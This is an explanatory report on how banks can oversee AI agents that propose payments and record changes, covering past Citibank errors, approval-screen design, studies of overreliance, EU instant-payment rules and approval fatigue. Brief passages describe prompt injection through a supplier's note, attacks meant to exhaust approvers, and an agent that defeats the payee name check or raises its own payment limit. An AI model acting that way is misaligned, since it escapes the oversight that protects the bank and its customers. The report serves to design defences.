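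| Customer's address | The old address | Letters and cards already delivered |
| Beneficial owner | The correct owners, followed by new screening | Payments made for someone the bank should have stopped |
| Identity decision on an applicant | The application, by reopening it | A refusal letter that gave the wrong reasons |

The last row matters in the United States because lenders must tell rejected applicants the actual reasons. Guda and colleagues point out that a planted value can make the stated reasons false, and that the lender may find out only after sending the letter.

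Some stolen payments are recovered. In 2025 an FBI team that asks banks to freeze stolen funds acted in 3,900 cases and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion that criminals had tried to take, or 58%. The cases covered several kinds of fraud, all reported in time for the team to act, so the rate is probably lower for a theft discovered a month later. Luck also helped in April 2025, when an Oregon city office sent more than $6 million to an account that the team had flagged a month earlier after a fraud in Missouri. The receiving bank queried the wire, and the sender's bank recalled it.

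To limit the permanent damage, the bank has to find every action that relied on the wrong record. It should log the old and new values, the time, the source document and the identity that made each change, and note which version of the record each payment or screening used. Guda and colleagues found that auditors could not match their system's log of agent actions to individual cases until every step carried a case number.

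Any employee should be able to freeze a suspect record at once, but restoring the old value needs the same dual control and call-back as any other change, because a thief could present a false account number as a correction. The bank should also restore only the affected field, not the whole record. If an agent wrongly changed a customer's phone number on Monday and the customer reported a new address on Wednesday, restoring Sunday's record would send her next card to her old home.

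## What the checker sees, from the Revlon payment of 2020 to agent approval screens

Most controls on payments and records end with an employee looking at a screen and deciding whether to approve, and the employee can judge only what the screen shows. Citigroup has had three well-documented errors in which staff approved or confirmed a sum more than a hundred times too large. None involved an AI agent, but each shows a different way a screen can mislead a careful person.

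### The Revlon payment

In 2020 Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. On 11 August it meant to pass on about $7.8 million of interest, but it also sent the lenders roughly $894 million of its own money, enough to repay the outstanding principal three years early.

The Second Circuit's appeals ruling, *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), explains how this happened. A few lenders were swapping their share of the loan for a new one, and Revlon chose to pay every lender the interest due so far. The easiest way to do this in Flexcube, Citibank's loan software, was to enter the whole loan as repaid. Flexcube would then pay the interest, while staff directed the principal to a "wash account", an account inside the bank. Flexcube sent payments out by wire unless staff overrode its default setting.

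Citibank's "six-eye" procedure required three people to approve the transaction. A maker and a checker at the contractor Wipro in India entered and reviewed it, and a senior Citibank manager in Delaware gave final approval. The trial judge, Jesse Furman, found that to keep the principal in the bank, the maker had to enter the wash account in three fields, labelled "front", "fund" and "principal". The maker filled in only "principal", and all three people believed that was enough.

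The amount could not have alerted the checkers, because $894 million was supposed to appear on the screen. Only the destination was wrong, and nothing showed it plainly. Flexcube warned that funds would leave the bank, without giving the amount. That warning would also have been accurate for a correct payment, because the interest was meant to leave.

The third reviewer added little because he shared the other two's misunderstanding. Three people who each miss one error in ten will all miss the same error only one time in a thousand if their misses are unrelated, but adding reviewers doesn't help if they all misread the same field. An approval screen that compared the total leaving the bank, about $900 million, with the $7.8 million Revlon had sent would have been clear even to someone who didn't know Flexcube.

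Citibank noticed the next day and asked for the principal back. Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, according to the law firm Choate (2022), but others kept more than $500 million. In February 2021 Furman ruled for those lenders under discharge for value, a New York rule that can let a creditor keep a mistaken payment of a debt it is owed.

The Second Circuit overturned his decision in September 2022 because the loan was not yet due and the lenders had reason to suspect a mistake. Nobody had told them of an early repayment, Revlon appeared deeply insolvent, and its loan was trading at 20% to 30% of face value. The ruling would not help a bank that accidentally repaid a loan on its due date to lenders who suspected nothing.

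### The 711 warnings

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, the UK's conduct regulator, the trader typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field. The software treated this as 58 million units of a share index and built a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

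The trader then checked the size of the basket in a field that depended on an outside price feed, which was down. The software used a default price of −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for a sale. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. The trader could click "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all", and chose to override. Sixty-five of the warnings were hard blocks, which no trader could override, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, the regulator that supervises the largest UK banks and investment firms. The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the orders. A final box showed the total of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

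The firm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order 14 minutes later, and it lost $48 million. The two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

In this case the correct total was on the screen, and the trader still confirmed it. The trader was also checking their own work, after one field had seemed to settle the question and the software had let them dismiss a pop-up without reading it. A clearer display might have helped, but the FCA concluded that a hard block on the total value of the basket would have prevented the incident. The firm's New York desk had used one since 2013. London added one eleven days after the error and set it at $4 billion, about 69 times what the trader meant to sell. A limit that high stops the largest errors, but the person at the screen still has to catch smaller ones.

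One warning was that the software could not calculate the total without market data, but the software still let the trader continue. A bank should treat a check that could not run as a reason to hold the action.

### The $81 trillion credit

The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025) reprints a Financial Times report based on an internal account and people familiar with the event. In March 2024, sanctions screening blocked four payments, totalling $280, to a customer's escrow account in Brazil. Staff cleared them, but the payments stayed stuck, and in April the technology team told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The screen's amount field was prefilled with 15 zeros, which the employee needed to delete but did not.

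A second employee, assigned to check the entry, also missed the error. A third noticed a problem with the bank's account balances and caught the error 90 minutes after the bank had posted the entry, as Fortune (2025) also reported. Citi reversed the entry hours later and said that no money had left the bank and that its controls would have stopped any from leaving.

The third employee succeeded by looking at different information, much as the reconciler does in an ordinary payment. Citi had 10 near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024 and 13 in 2023. Banks do not have to report near misses to regulators, so nobody knows how common they are at other banks.

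In all three cases the software supplied something nobody had chosen: a wire to outside accounts, a price of −1, and a row of zeros. AI agents make this problem worse because they can fill in every field, and an amount the agent guessed looks the same as one it copied from the invoice. The approval screen should therefore show where each value came from.

### What an approval screen should contain

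Suppose an agent has prepared a payment for a £48,000 invoice from Acme Ltd, the firm that maintains the bank's cash machines. Twelve days ago somebody changed Acme's account number after an email request, and nobody called Acme to confirm the change. The shortest possible approval screen would read "Approve payment to Acme Ltd, £48,000". Everything on it is true, and a manager who knows Acme would probably approve. A full screen for the same payment might look like this.

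| Part of the screen | What the manager reads |
|---|---|
| Effect | £48,000 leaves the bank at 16:00 today for Acme Ltd, account ending 4471 |
| Old and new values | Account ending 9032 until 12 days ago, now 4471 |
| Sources | Original invoice, purchase order, service record, email asking for the new account |
| Checks passed | Amount matches the order; invoice not paid before; within your limit |
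| Checks not done | No call to Acme on a number already on file |
| If this is wrong | You can cancel until 16:00; after that, recovery depends on the receiving bank |
| Choices | Approve, refuse with a reason, or send back with a question or correction |

The first line describes what will happen to the money, but agent software often shows only the command the agent wants to run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of problems with agents and computer files and counts 31 in which the approval request was uninformative. In one, the user saw a routine-looking command to run a setup script, and approving it allowed any code in the script to run. The banking equivalent would be asking a checker to approve "Run payment batch 118" without showing the payments in the batch.

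Comparing the old and new values helps the manager notice what is unusual without having to remember Acme's old account number. For a change to a customer's address, the screen should show the two versions side by side, with the altered characters marked. For a payment, the most useful comparisons are with the supplier record, the last few payments to the same supplier, and the money the bank has received to fund it, as in the Revlon case.

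The manager needs the original document as well as the agent's extract. The software should also flag any text in the file that does not appear on the printed page, such as an instruction in white type. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of how people's dealings with agents go wrong, describes a problem called "unclear provenance", in which users cannot tell whether information was retrieved or generated, or whether a person has checked it. A label beside each value ("from invoice", "from supplier record", "estimated by agent") would solve much of this problem.

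Listing the checks that have not been done matters more than listing those that have. A row of green ticks suggests that everything is in order and doesn't show that nobody has called Acme. The bank's policy engine should disable the approve button until an employee has recorded the call, and the screen should list the call as not done so that the manager knows why he can't approve yet.

How much care an approval deserves depends partly on whether the action can be undone. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with software practitioners and a follow-up survey, finds that people deciding what to permit an agent care whether the action matches what they wanted, whether they can undo it, and whether they can work out afterwards what happened. The approval screen's line on reversibility should give a time, because "reversible" could mean that the payment can be cancelled until 16:00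 or that it can be recovered only if the supplier's bank agrees to help.

The trader in 2022 could only override the warnings or cancel everything. A manager who spots one wrong digit needs to be able to correct it. But if he changes the amount and approves it, he is both maker and checker for that amount, so the software should send the corrected payment to someone else. It should also record his refusals and show them to the next approver if the agent proposes the same invoice again in a slightly different form.

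Ordinary software should build the approval screen from the payment message that the bank will release. Otherwise, whatever misled the agent could mislead the manager too. The approval should cover the exact values in that message, and any later change to them should cancel it.

### Whether a fuller screen helps

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested approval screens on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each person saw one of four designs and decided on 12 requests from an agent, six legitimate and six that broke the user's instructions. In the paper's main example, a user wants an auditor to receive summary totals only. A planted instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. Both the recipient and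 the tool are allowed, so the request looks harmless to anyone who does not know what the file contains.

| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Adds the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Adds the user's instructions and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
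| Same facts, with the consequence stated and linked to its evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The screen in the last row shows the same facts as the one above it, plus a statement such as "the attachment was built from raw invoice rows", with links to the supporting steps. The benefit of adding this statement is uncertain. After adjustment, the rate of harmful approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with it, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, and Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance. When a violation depended on a link across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each screen, possibly because one sentence is too little to explain a long chain.

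The fuller screens also led people to refuse more legitimate requests. Suppose the experiment's rates held at a bank whose agent proposes 400 payments a day, four of them bad. With the short description, a manager would approve about two bad payments and refuse 33 good ones. With the fullest screen, he would approve one bad payment and refuse 56 good ones. A bank would probably see fewer refusals, because half the requests in the experiment were harmful and the volunteers had good reason to be suspicious. A less suspicious manager might also approve more bad payments, even before counting the effect of 400 requests a day on his attention.

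The experiment assumed that the consequence statement was correct. In a separate test without participants, the software that generates the statement detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and a reviewer would have received no useful statement about the others. Hossain and colleagues had the software distinguish "violation" from "unknown" and block both. That is the right way to handle a failure like that of the price feed in 2022.

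### When the agent explains itself

An agent can also write a paragraph explaining why the payment is correct. Banks may like this because the manager can read the explanation and the auditor can keep it on file, but research on whether such explanations help people catch errors is mostly discouraging.

The concern is overreliance, which *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, defines as accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong or handing it decisions it should not make. Zhang and colleagues found in 2020 that showing an AI system's confidence helped people decide how far to trust it but did not make their decisions more accurate. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people agree with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong. Both studies were done before language models were common and used older AI systems, whose explanations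 were things such as lists of the factors behind a prediction.

Language models can write fluent arguments for any conclusion, which could make the problem worse. Kim and colleagues found that such explanations increased people's reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies in the explanations reduced reliance on incorrect ones. These findings support showing the invoice on the approval screen.

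Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates eight hard science and mathematics problems with an AI's answers, half of them wrong. Participants could not realistically solve the problems themselves and earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly. Each of five groups of 25 saw different material alongside the answers. The second column below is derived from the accuracy figures the study reports.

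| What people saw with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53% | 61% |
| An argument that the answer is correct | 58% | 75% |
| The model's full reasoning | 55% | 76% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 52% | 65% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 47% | 68% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided version improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but their data are less clear-cut. The full reasoning gave the same overall accuracy as the two-sided version, 60.4%, and the one-sided argument increased acceptance of right answers more than of wrong ones. With about 100 wrong answers per group, a six-point gap could easily be chance. Still, only the two-sided version noticeably reduced acceptance of wrong answers, and approving a wrong payment is more expensive than rejecting a right one.

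In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions without making their decisions more accurate. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. People given no explanation had some ability to tell the two apart. Persuasive explanations also made decision times longer and less predictable.

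There is also good evidence that explanations can help people correct an AI's mistakes. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. People who saw a language model's explanation answered 72.5% correctly, against 48.5% for those who saw only its prediction. They also corrected 47.5% of its mistakes, against 27.5%. Even under the best design tested, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

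The difference is probably whether people can check the explanation. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of the argument with the text. The participants in Palod and colleagues' study could not do this. A manager who sees only the agent's account of an invoice is like those participants, while one who also has the invoice, the order and the supplier record open is closer to the LSAT reader. This is my interpretation, since no experiment here tested bank staff on payments.

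I would leave the agent's argument off the first screen. If the bank includes it, each claim should link to the document that supports it, and fixed rules should produce the reasons against paying, such as a new account number or an amount well above the last invoice. An agent fooled by a forged invoice is unlikely to raise the right objection.

*Show me the evidence* also describes another kind of remedy, which makes people consider the evidence for themselves. For a first payment to a new account, the software could hide the agent's recommendation until the manager has typed in the account number the supplier gave over the phone, and then compare that number with the one in the payment. This would take perhaps half a minute and leave a record of the number the manager typed, which a click would not. It would also catch the changed account at Acme, provided the manager takes the number from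 the call and not from the screen.

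## Instant payments that cannot be recalled, up to the EU mandate of 2025

The approval screen for the Acme invoice showed that the manager could cancel the £48,000 payment until 16:00. If the bank had sent it as an instant payment, he would have had a few seconds. An instant payment moves money between bank accounts within seconds, at any time, and the sender has no right to take it back.

### How an instant payment becomes final

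Suppose a company in Lyon pays a supplier in Madrid. The company authorises the payment, and its bank checks that the account holds enough money, sets the amount aside and sends a message to the supplier's bank through a clearing system. The supplier's bank accepts, the clearing system moves the money between the two banks, and the supplier's bank credits the supplier and reports back. *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) requires the company's bank to restore the company's account if that report does not arrive within ten seconds.

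Once the supplier has the money, the payment is final, and neither the company nor its bank can reverse it without the other side's agreement. The supplier can spend the money or ship goods at once, so its bank could lose money if senders could reverse payments an hour later. FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant system, also settles each payment individually between the banks' accounts at the Fed. In the UK's Faster Payments, the payee gets the money immediately but the banks settle their net totals later. The payer can't reverse the payment in either system.

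Wires are also final, with "no undo button," as Wealth.com co-founder Danny Lohrfink says in The Daily Upside's *Why Some Banks Are Blocking AI Access*. But banks mostly send wires during business hours, often after an employee has looked at the larger ones, and a customer can still cancel one waiting in the queue.

Batch payments allow more time. The US ACH network, which carries salaries and bill payments, settles payments in groups, on the same day or within two business days. Its rules let the sender reverse a duplicate or a wrong amount within five banking days of settlement, although the reversal fails if the payee has emptied the account. Cards offer the most protection, because a cardholder can often dispute a payment for up to 120 days and the card network can take the money back from the merchant's bank.

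### From Faster Payments to the euro-area mandate

The UK launched Faster Payments in 2008. In the United States, The Clearing House, which large banks own, started RTP in 2017, and the Federal Reserve followed with FedNow in 2023. European banks agreed on a common scheme for instant euro payments, which has run since November 2017, according to the European Payments Council's *SEPA Instant Credit Transfer*. The council, a banking industry body, writes the scheme's rules.

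Banks could choose whether to join the euro scheme, and many did not. When the EU passed its regulation in March 2024, at least a third of EU payment providers still offered no instant euro transfers. The regulation requires any provider that offers ordinary euro transfers to offer instant ones too, at no higher charge. Euro-area banks had to accept instant transfers from 9 January 2025 and send them from 9 October 2025 (Agence Europe, *Euro area payment service providers now required to offer instant transfers*, 2025). Banks in EU countries outside the euro have until January 2027 to receive them and until July 2027 to send them.

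| System | Limit per payment | Earlier limits |
|---|---|---|
| Faster Payments (UK) | £1 million | £250,000 until February 2022 |
| RTP (US) | $10 million | $1 million until February 2025 |
| FedNow (US) | $10 million since November 2025 | $500,000 at launch, $1 million from mid-2025 |
| Euro scheme | None since October 2025 | €15,000 at launch, later €100,000 |

American Banker's *FedNow to raise transaction limit to $10 million* reports that the Federal Reserve attributed the higher limit to "commercial demand". FedNow carried 2.73 million payments worth $271 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Crowdfund Insider's *FedNow’s Rate Limit Increase to $10 Million “Pivotal”* (2026). The average payment was about $99,000, so most of the money probably comes from businesses. The European Payments Council's *SEPA Instant Payments* and Finance Magnates' *Europe’s Banks Brace for 24/7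 Transfers* give the older euro caps.

These are system-wide ceilings, and a bank can set lower ones. FedNow also lets a bank set thresholds for the value and number of payments for each customer group, according to Federal Reserve Financial Services' *FedNow® Service announces new risk mitigation features and $1 million transaction limit*. These thresholds work like the cumulative limits and velocity caps a bank would put on its own agent.

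In the EU, customers can set their own maximum for instant payments, per day or per payment, and can change it at any time before placing an order. This is risky for a company that gives an agent its banking login, because an agent that reaches the limit could raise it. Only employees should have permission to change the limit.

### Approval before the clock starts

Ten seconds is too short for anyone to review a payment. A manager who spends three minutes on an invoice takes 18 times that long. The scheme's rules are slightly tighter than the law. Payment Expert (2026) reports that the European Payments Council cut its processing deadlines from 10, 20 and 25 seconds to 5, 7 and 9 seconds.

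The EU had to move one human check for this reason. Many banks used to compare the payer and payee of every transfer with sanctions lists. Most matches were false alarms, but employees could not clear them in time, so banks rejected the payments. The regulation now requires banks to check all their customers against the EU's asset-freeze lists at least once a day and forbids them to repeat that check during an instant payment. A bank can similarly finish approving its agent's payments before submitting them.

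The ten-second limit starts when the payer's authorisation reaches the bank, according to the European Commission's answers to banks' questions about the regulation, which the Czech Ministry of Finance (2024) has published. This applies even if a third-party provider submits the payment details earlier. By the same logic, an agent could prepare a payment at 3 a.m. and an employee could approve it at 9 a.m. without breaking the ten-second rule. Once the employee has approved it, however, the bank's remaining checks, such as whether the account holds enough money, count towards the ten seconds. The answers date from July 2024, and the Commission updated them a year later, according to its *Clarification of requirements of the Instant Payments Regulation* (2024).

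The regulation also allows a hold window. If the payer and its bank agree on a time for the payment, the order counts as received at that time. An agent could place an order at 3 a.m. for 10 a.m., giving employees an hour or so after they arrive to stop it. A company should first ask its bank how late it can cancel, because under EU payment law the right to cancel a scheduled payment normally ends on the business day before. A bank that is paying its own supplier can avoid this problem by holding the order in its own system until 10 a.m.

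### The IMF note on agents and settlement

*How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note that the International Monetary Fund published in April, considers how agents should fit into payment systems generally. The note gives Davidovic and Tourpe's views, not the IMF's. They see the main danger in letting a language model, whose answers can vary, make irreversible payments without proper controls.

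The proposal divides the work into three layers. In the intent layer, the agent interprets what the user wants and drafts an instruction. In the control layer, the instruction must pass fixed checks against a mandate, which is a signed record of what the user has allowed the agent to do, and against rules on fraud and money laundering. The control layer returns a failed instruction to the agent or stops it. In the settlement layer, the payment system carries out instructions that pass, without interpreting them again.

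The control layer acts as a policy engine and should stop an agent from exceeding its authority. It is much weaker against a payment that is within the agent's authority but based on false information, such as the changed account number at Acme.

Davidovic and Tourpe therefore also suggest human approval for high-value or high-risk payments, and "kill switches" that interrupt an agent before settlement. They prefer several switches at different points, with increasingly severe responses, because a single switch could fail or give an attacker a way to halt all payments.

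The note also covers the costs of human approval. Citing the Bank of England, it explains that a delayed payment can disrupt a bank's plans for having enough cash in the right place. People also struggle when many failures arrive together, so the note recommends automatic safeguards in addition to human approval. Agents built on similar models might pay at the same moment, which could strain several banks' cash at once. The note offers a framework and reviews early experiments, but it has no data on how often agents send wrong payments, so it is more useful for designing controls than for estimating the risk.

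### A payment at 3 a.m.

Suppose an AI agent at a euro-area bank finishes matching a supplier's €48,000 invoice at 3 a.m. on a Saturday, and no checker is at work until 9 a.m. on Monday.

The bank can hold the payment until a human can check it. The supplier then waits 54 hours, which costs it about €6 at 2% interest, or nothing if the invoice is not due for another three weeks. The delay matters much more when the bank needs to top up an account at another institution or pay for an emergency repair. To avoid delays entirely, the bank would have to staff a checker's desk for all 168 hours of the week, which is nearly five full-time jobs at 35 hours each, before holidays and sickness. The checkers might have little to do at night.

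The bank can also let the agent pay immediately, but only to payees that employees have already verified. A thief's account would not be on the list unless the thief had changed the supplier record first. The agent could still pay a genuine supplier twice or send €84,000 instead of €48,000, but the money would be with a company the bank knows, and the bank could probably deduct the excess from the next invoice. Employees have to maintain the list, and new suppliers have to wait to be verified.

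The bank could also set a low cap on what the agent may send alone, such as €1,000 per payment and €10,000 a night. This suits small customer refunds, but the €48,000 invoice would still have to wait until Monday. Errors on all three nights of a weekend could cost €30,000, so the bank may want one limit for the whole weekend.

Finally, the bank can send the payment as an ordinary euro transfer, which normally arrives by the next business day. If the bank releases these transfers on Monday afternoon, employees can review them that morning. The agent must choose the ordinary transfer at the start. Banks asked the Commission whether a failed instant payment could automatically become an ordinary one, partly because a payment that needs two people's authorisation is hard to restart quickly. The Commission replied that the regulation does not provide for this.

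Ordinary euro transfers give the sender more time before the money leaves, but no better chance of recovering it afterwards, because they have the same recall procedures as instant transfers. A company that uses an agent may not have this slower option, because the European Commission accepts that a bank may offer its customers only instant transfers. The nearest substitute is then a scheduled instant payment.

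For this invoice, an ordinary transfer or a hold until Monday seems best, because nobody needs the money on a Saturday night. Paying immediately without human approval makes more sense for small sums to verified payees. A bank that regularly has large payments that cannot wait should pay for an on-call approver.

### Matching the name to the account

A bank transfer goes to an account number, and banks long ignored the name the payer typed. In 2020, the UK's largest banks began checking that name against the account holder's, a service called Confirmation of Payee. The EU regulation made a similar check, verification of payee, compulsory for euro-area banks in October 2025, for both ordinary and instant transfers.

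The payer's bank must ask the payee's bank whether the name belongs to the account before the payer can authorise the payment. If the name is almost right, the payer sees the name the payee's bank has on file. If it is wrong, the payer gets a warning that the money may go to someone else. The payer can ignore the warning, because the regulation does not let the check prevent a payment.

The check would probably catch the changed account number at Acme if the thief's account were in the thief's own name. It could miss a thief who had opened an account for a company with a nearly identical name, or who had persuaded the bank to change the supplier's name along with its account number. It would not catch a duplicate payment or a wrong amount, because the account does belong to the supplier.

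An agent could also defeat the name check while trying to be helpful. If the check on "Acme Ltd" shows that the account belongs to "Acme Holdings Ltd", the agent could copy that name into the order, try again and get a match. The policy engine should take the name from the supplier record and hold any payment whose name does not match on the first try.

Businesses that submit many payments in one file may opt out of the check. This spares them hundreds of harmless mismatches, but it is a bad choice for files that an agent prepares overnight, because an employee might not look at the individual payments.

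The check also affects who pays for a mistake. A bank that performs it properly is not liable if its customer supplied the wrong account number, but a bank that fails to perform it must refund the customer if the money goes to the wrong account as a result. When a bank's agent pays the bank's own supplier, the bank bears the loss, as it would with a wire. The regulation appears to let the paying bank claim compensation from the payee's bank if that bank caused the loss by wrongly confirming the name.

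### Asking for the money back

Euro payments have a recall procedure, but a recall is only a request. The European Payments Council's *Clarification Paper on SCT and SCT Inst Scheme Rulebooks* (2025) distinguishes it from a "request for recall by the originator", which covers different mistakes. The table shows how both procedures apply to errors an agent might make.

| Agent's mistake | Does the name check help? | Procedure and time limit | Who can agree to return the money |
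|---|---|---|---|
| Pays an invoice twice | No | Recall, 10 banking business days | The payee, or its bank if the law or a contract allows |
| Pays a thief's account from a forged invoice | Usually | Probably a recall for fraud, 13 months | The payee, or its bank if the law or a contract allows |
| Sends €84,000 instead of €48,000 | No | Request for recall, 13 months | The payee only |
| Pays the wrong supplier's account | Yes, if the order names the right supplier | Request for recall, 13 months | The payee only |

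The payee's bank has 15 banking business days to answer. It must refuse if the payee does not respond or if the account no longer holds enough money. A thief can therefore defeat the procedure by emptying the account and ignoring the request.

A bank can easily miss the ten-day limit for recalling duplicate payments. If an agent pays an invoice twice on Monday 2 November 2026, the bank has until 16 November to start a recall. Month-end reconciliation would find the duplicate too late, but daily reconciliation would find it in time. After the deadline, the bank can still send a request for recall, but the payee must agree to it.

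A bank can also request a recall for a "technical problem", and it might argue that an agent's malfunction is one. The payee's bank could then return the money itself in some cases. The argument looks weak for an agent that misread an invoice, however, because the clarification paper lists wrong account numbers and wrong amounts under the other procedure. The choice of reason matters because the ECB notes that the scheme now allows only one recall per instant payment.

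The US systems also let a sender ask for a payment back, but the payee's bank may decline. FedNow's $10 million limit applies to returns as well, according to Federal Reserve Financial Services' *Customer credit transfer and liquidity management transfer network limit increases* (2025), so a bank that agrees can return even the largest payment in a single transfer. UK banks have an agreed process for contacting the payee's bank about a misdirected payment, but if the payee claims a right to the money, the sender may have to go to court.

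### UK powers to delay and duties to reimburse

Since October 2024, UK banks have been able to delay an outgoing payment until the end of the fourth business day after they receive the order if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. The bank must tell the customer about the delay and the reason for it, unless doing so would be unlawful, and is liable for any charges or interest the delay causes.

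This power gives employees time to call a customer who seems to be paying a scammer, but it does little to control the bank's own AI agent. A bank can already hold its own supplier payments by not sending them. If the agent enters a wrong amount while processing a customer's payment, the power does not apply because there is no suspicion of fraud. It also does not help once a payment has been sent.

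Since October 2024, the UK's Payment Systems Regulator has required banks to reimburse people who were tricked into sending money through Faster Payments. The rule protects consumers, very small businesses and small charities, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank usually has to pay within five business days, and the bank that received the money pays half the cost. This encourages receiving banks to look for accounts that thieves use, which may make stolen payments easier to stop.

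A bank cannot claim its own losses under these rules. If a forged invoice fools the bank's agent and the approving manager, the bank loses whatever it cannot recover from the thief. The rules also exclude plain mistakes, so they would not cover a refund that the agent sent to the wrong customer.

If the agent takes money from a customer's account without the customer's authorisation, a bank in the EU or the UK generally has to refund the customer by the end of the next business day, whether or not the payee returns the money. If a recall later succeeds, the European Payments Council's paper allows the bank to put the returned money in an account of its own, since the customer already has the refund.

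## Approval fatigue once agents propose the work

Holding an agent's 3 a.m. payment until Monday protects the bank only if the checker reviews it properly on Monday. The bank can reasonably expect this when a handful of payments are waiting, but with several hundred in the queue, the checker may develop approval fatigue, a decline in attention caused by many requests, and start rubber-stamping (approving payments without real review).

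Developers of AI agents began with the rule banks already followed, that a person must approve every action. Much of the evidence on how this works comes from programmers. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, asked by default before writing any file or running any command, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Many users turned the requests off. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of the 290 reports of file problems involved users who had let the agent act without asking because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session. Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when short of time.

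*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, which both make AI agents, identify approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default on its individual and team plans, so Claude Code no longer asks users about most actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and most bank payments are closer to those changes than to edits to a draft program.

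### Thirty-four seconds per proposal

Suppose a bank's agents propose 3,000 payments and record changes a day, and four checkers each spend seven hours reviewing them. Their combined 28 hours allow about 34 seconds per proposal.

Thirty-four seconds per proposal is about as long as the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment took with the best of the four approval screens, and they still approved about a quarter of the harmful requests. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, whereas each of these checkers has to make 750 a day. The checkers also have 34 seconds per proposal only if nobody takes a break or makes a phone call, and if proposals arrive at an even rate.

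| What happens that day | Time per proposal |
|---|---|
| Steady work with no interruptions | 34 seconds |
| 60 proposals each need a ten-minute call to a supplier | 22 seconds for the rest |
| Half the proposals arrive in the last two hours | 19 seconds for that half |
| The agents propose twice as many actions | 17 seconds |

The bank would need 22 checkers to spend three minutes on each proposal. Four checkers could review 560 proposals a day, and the bank would have to handle the other 2,440 some other way.

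Checkers are also expensive compared with the agents they supervise. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent, while use of the language model made up 20% to 25%. A bank therefore has good reason to keep the same four checkers as its agents' output grows. Each increase then leaves slightly less time per review, though no one has decided to check less carefully.

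A criminal could also deliberately add to approvers' workload. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks designed to tire out the people who approve an agent's actions. For example, a criminal who can email invoices to a bank could send 200 with trivial faults in the morning and a forged one in the afternoon.

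### Rare errors are easy to miss

The strongest evidence that checkers will miss errors comes from laboratory experiments on visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later experiments that found the same pattern with letters, driving hazards, baggage images and mammograms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that the effect persists in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

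Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. An early explanation was that people who hardly ever see a target become more willing to answer "absent". *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes instead that their minds wander from the task more often. Either could happen to a checker who has approved 300 correct payments in a row.

If 1% of the 3,000 daily proposals are wrong, checkers who miss 30% of the 30 errors would let nine through, while checkers who miss 7% would let about two through. An accurate agent is still much better for the bank, because if half of the proposals were wrong, even checkers who missed only 7% of the errors would let 105 through. But a bank that tests its checkers on a training set in which half the payments are wrong will probably overestimate what share of errors they catch in ordinary work.

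The direction of the effect probably carries over to banks, but the 30% figure may not. Finding a knife in an X-ray depends on noticing it, whereas a checker who compares an account number with the supplier record digit by digit will find a difference however rare it is. Rarity is likely to affect whether he bothers to compare them. The size of the effect varies even in the laboratory, and untrained people can miss 40% or more of rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

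### When the checker defers to the agent

In visual-search experiments, people usually look for the target without help. A checker knows that the agent has already judged the payment correct, and may rely too heavily on that judgment. Researchers call this automation bias, and the evidence for it is more mixed.

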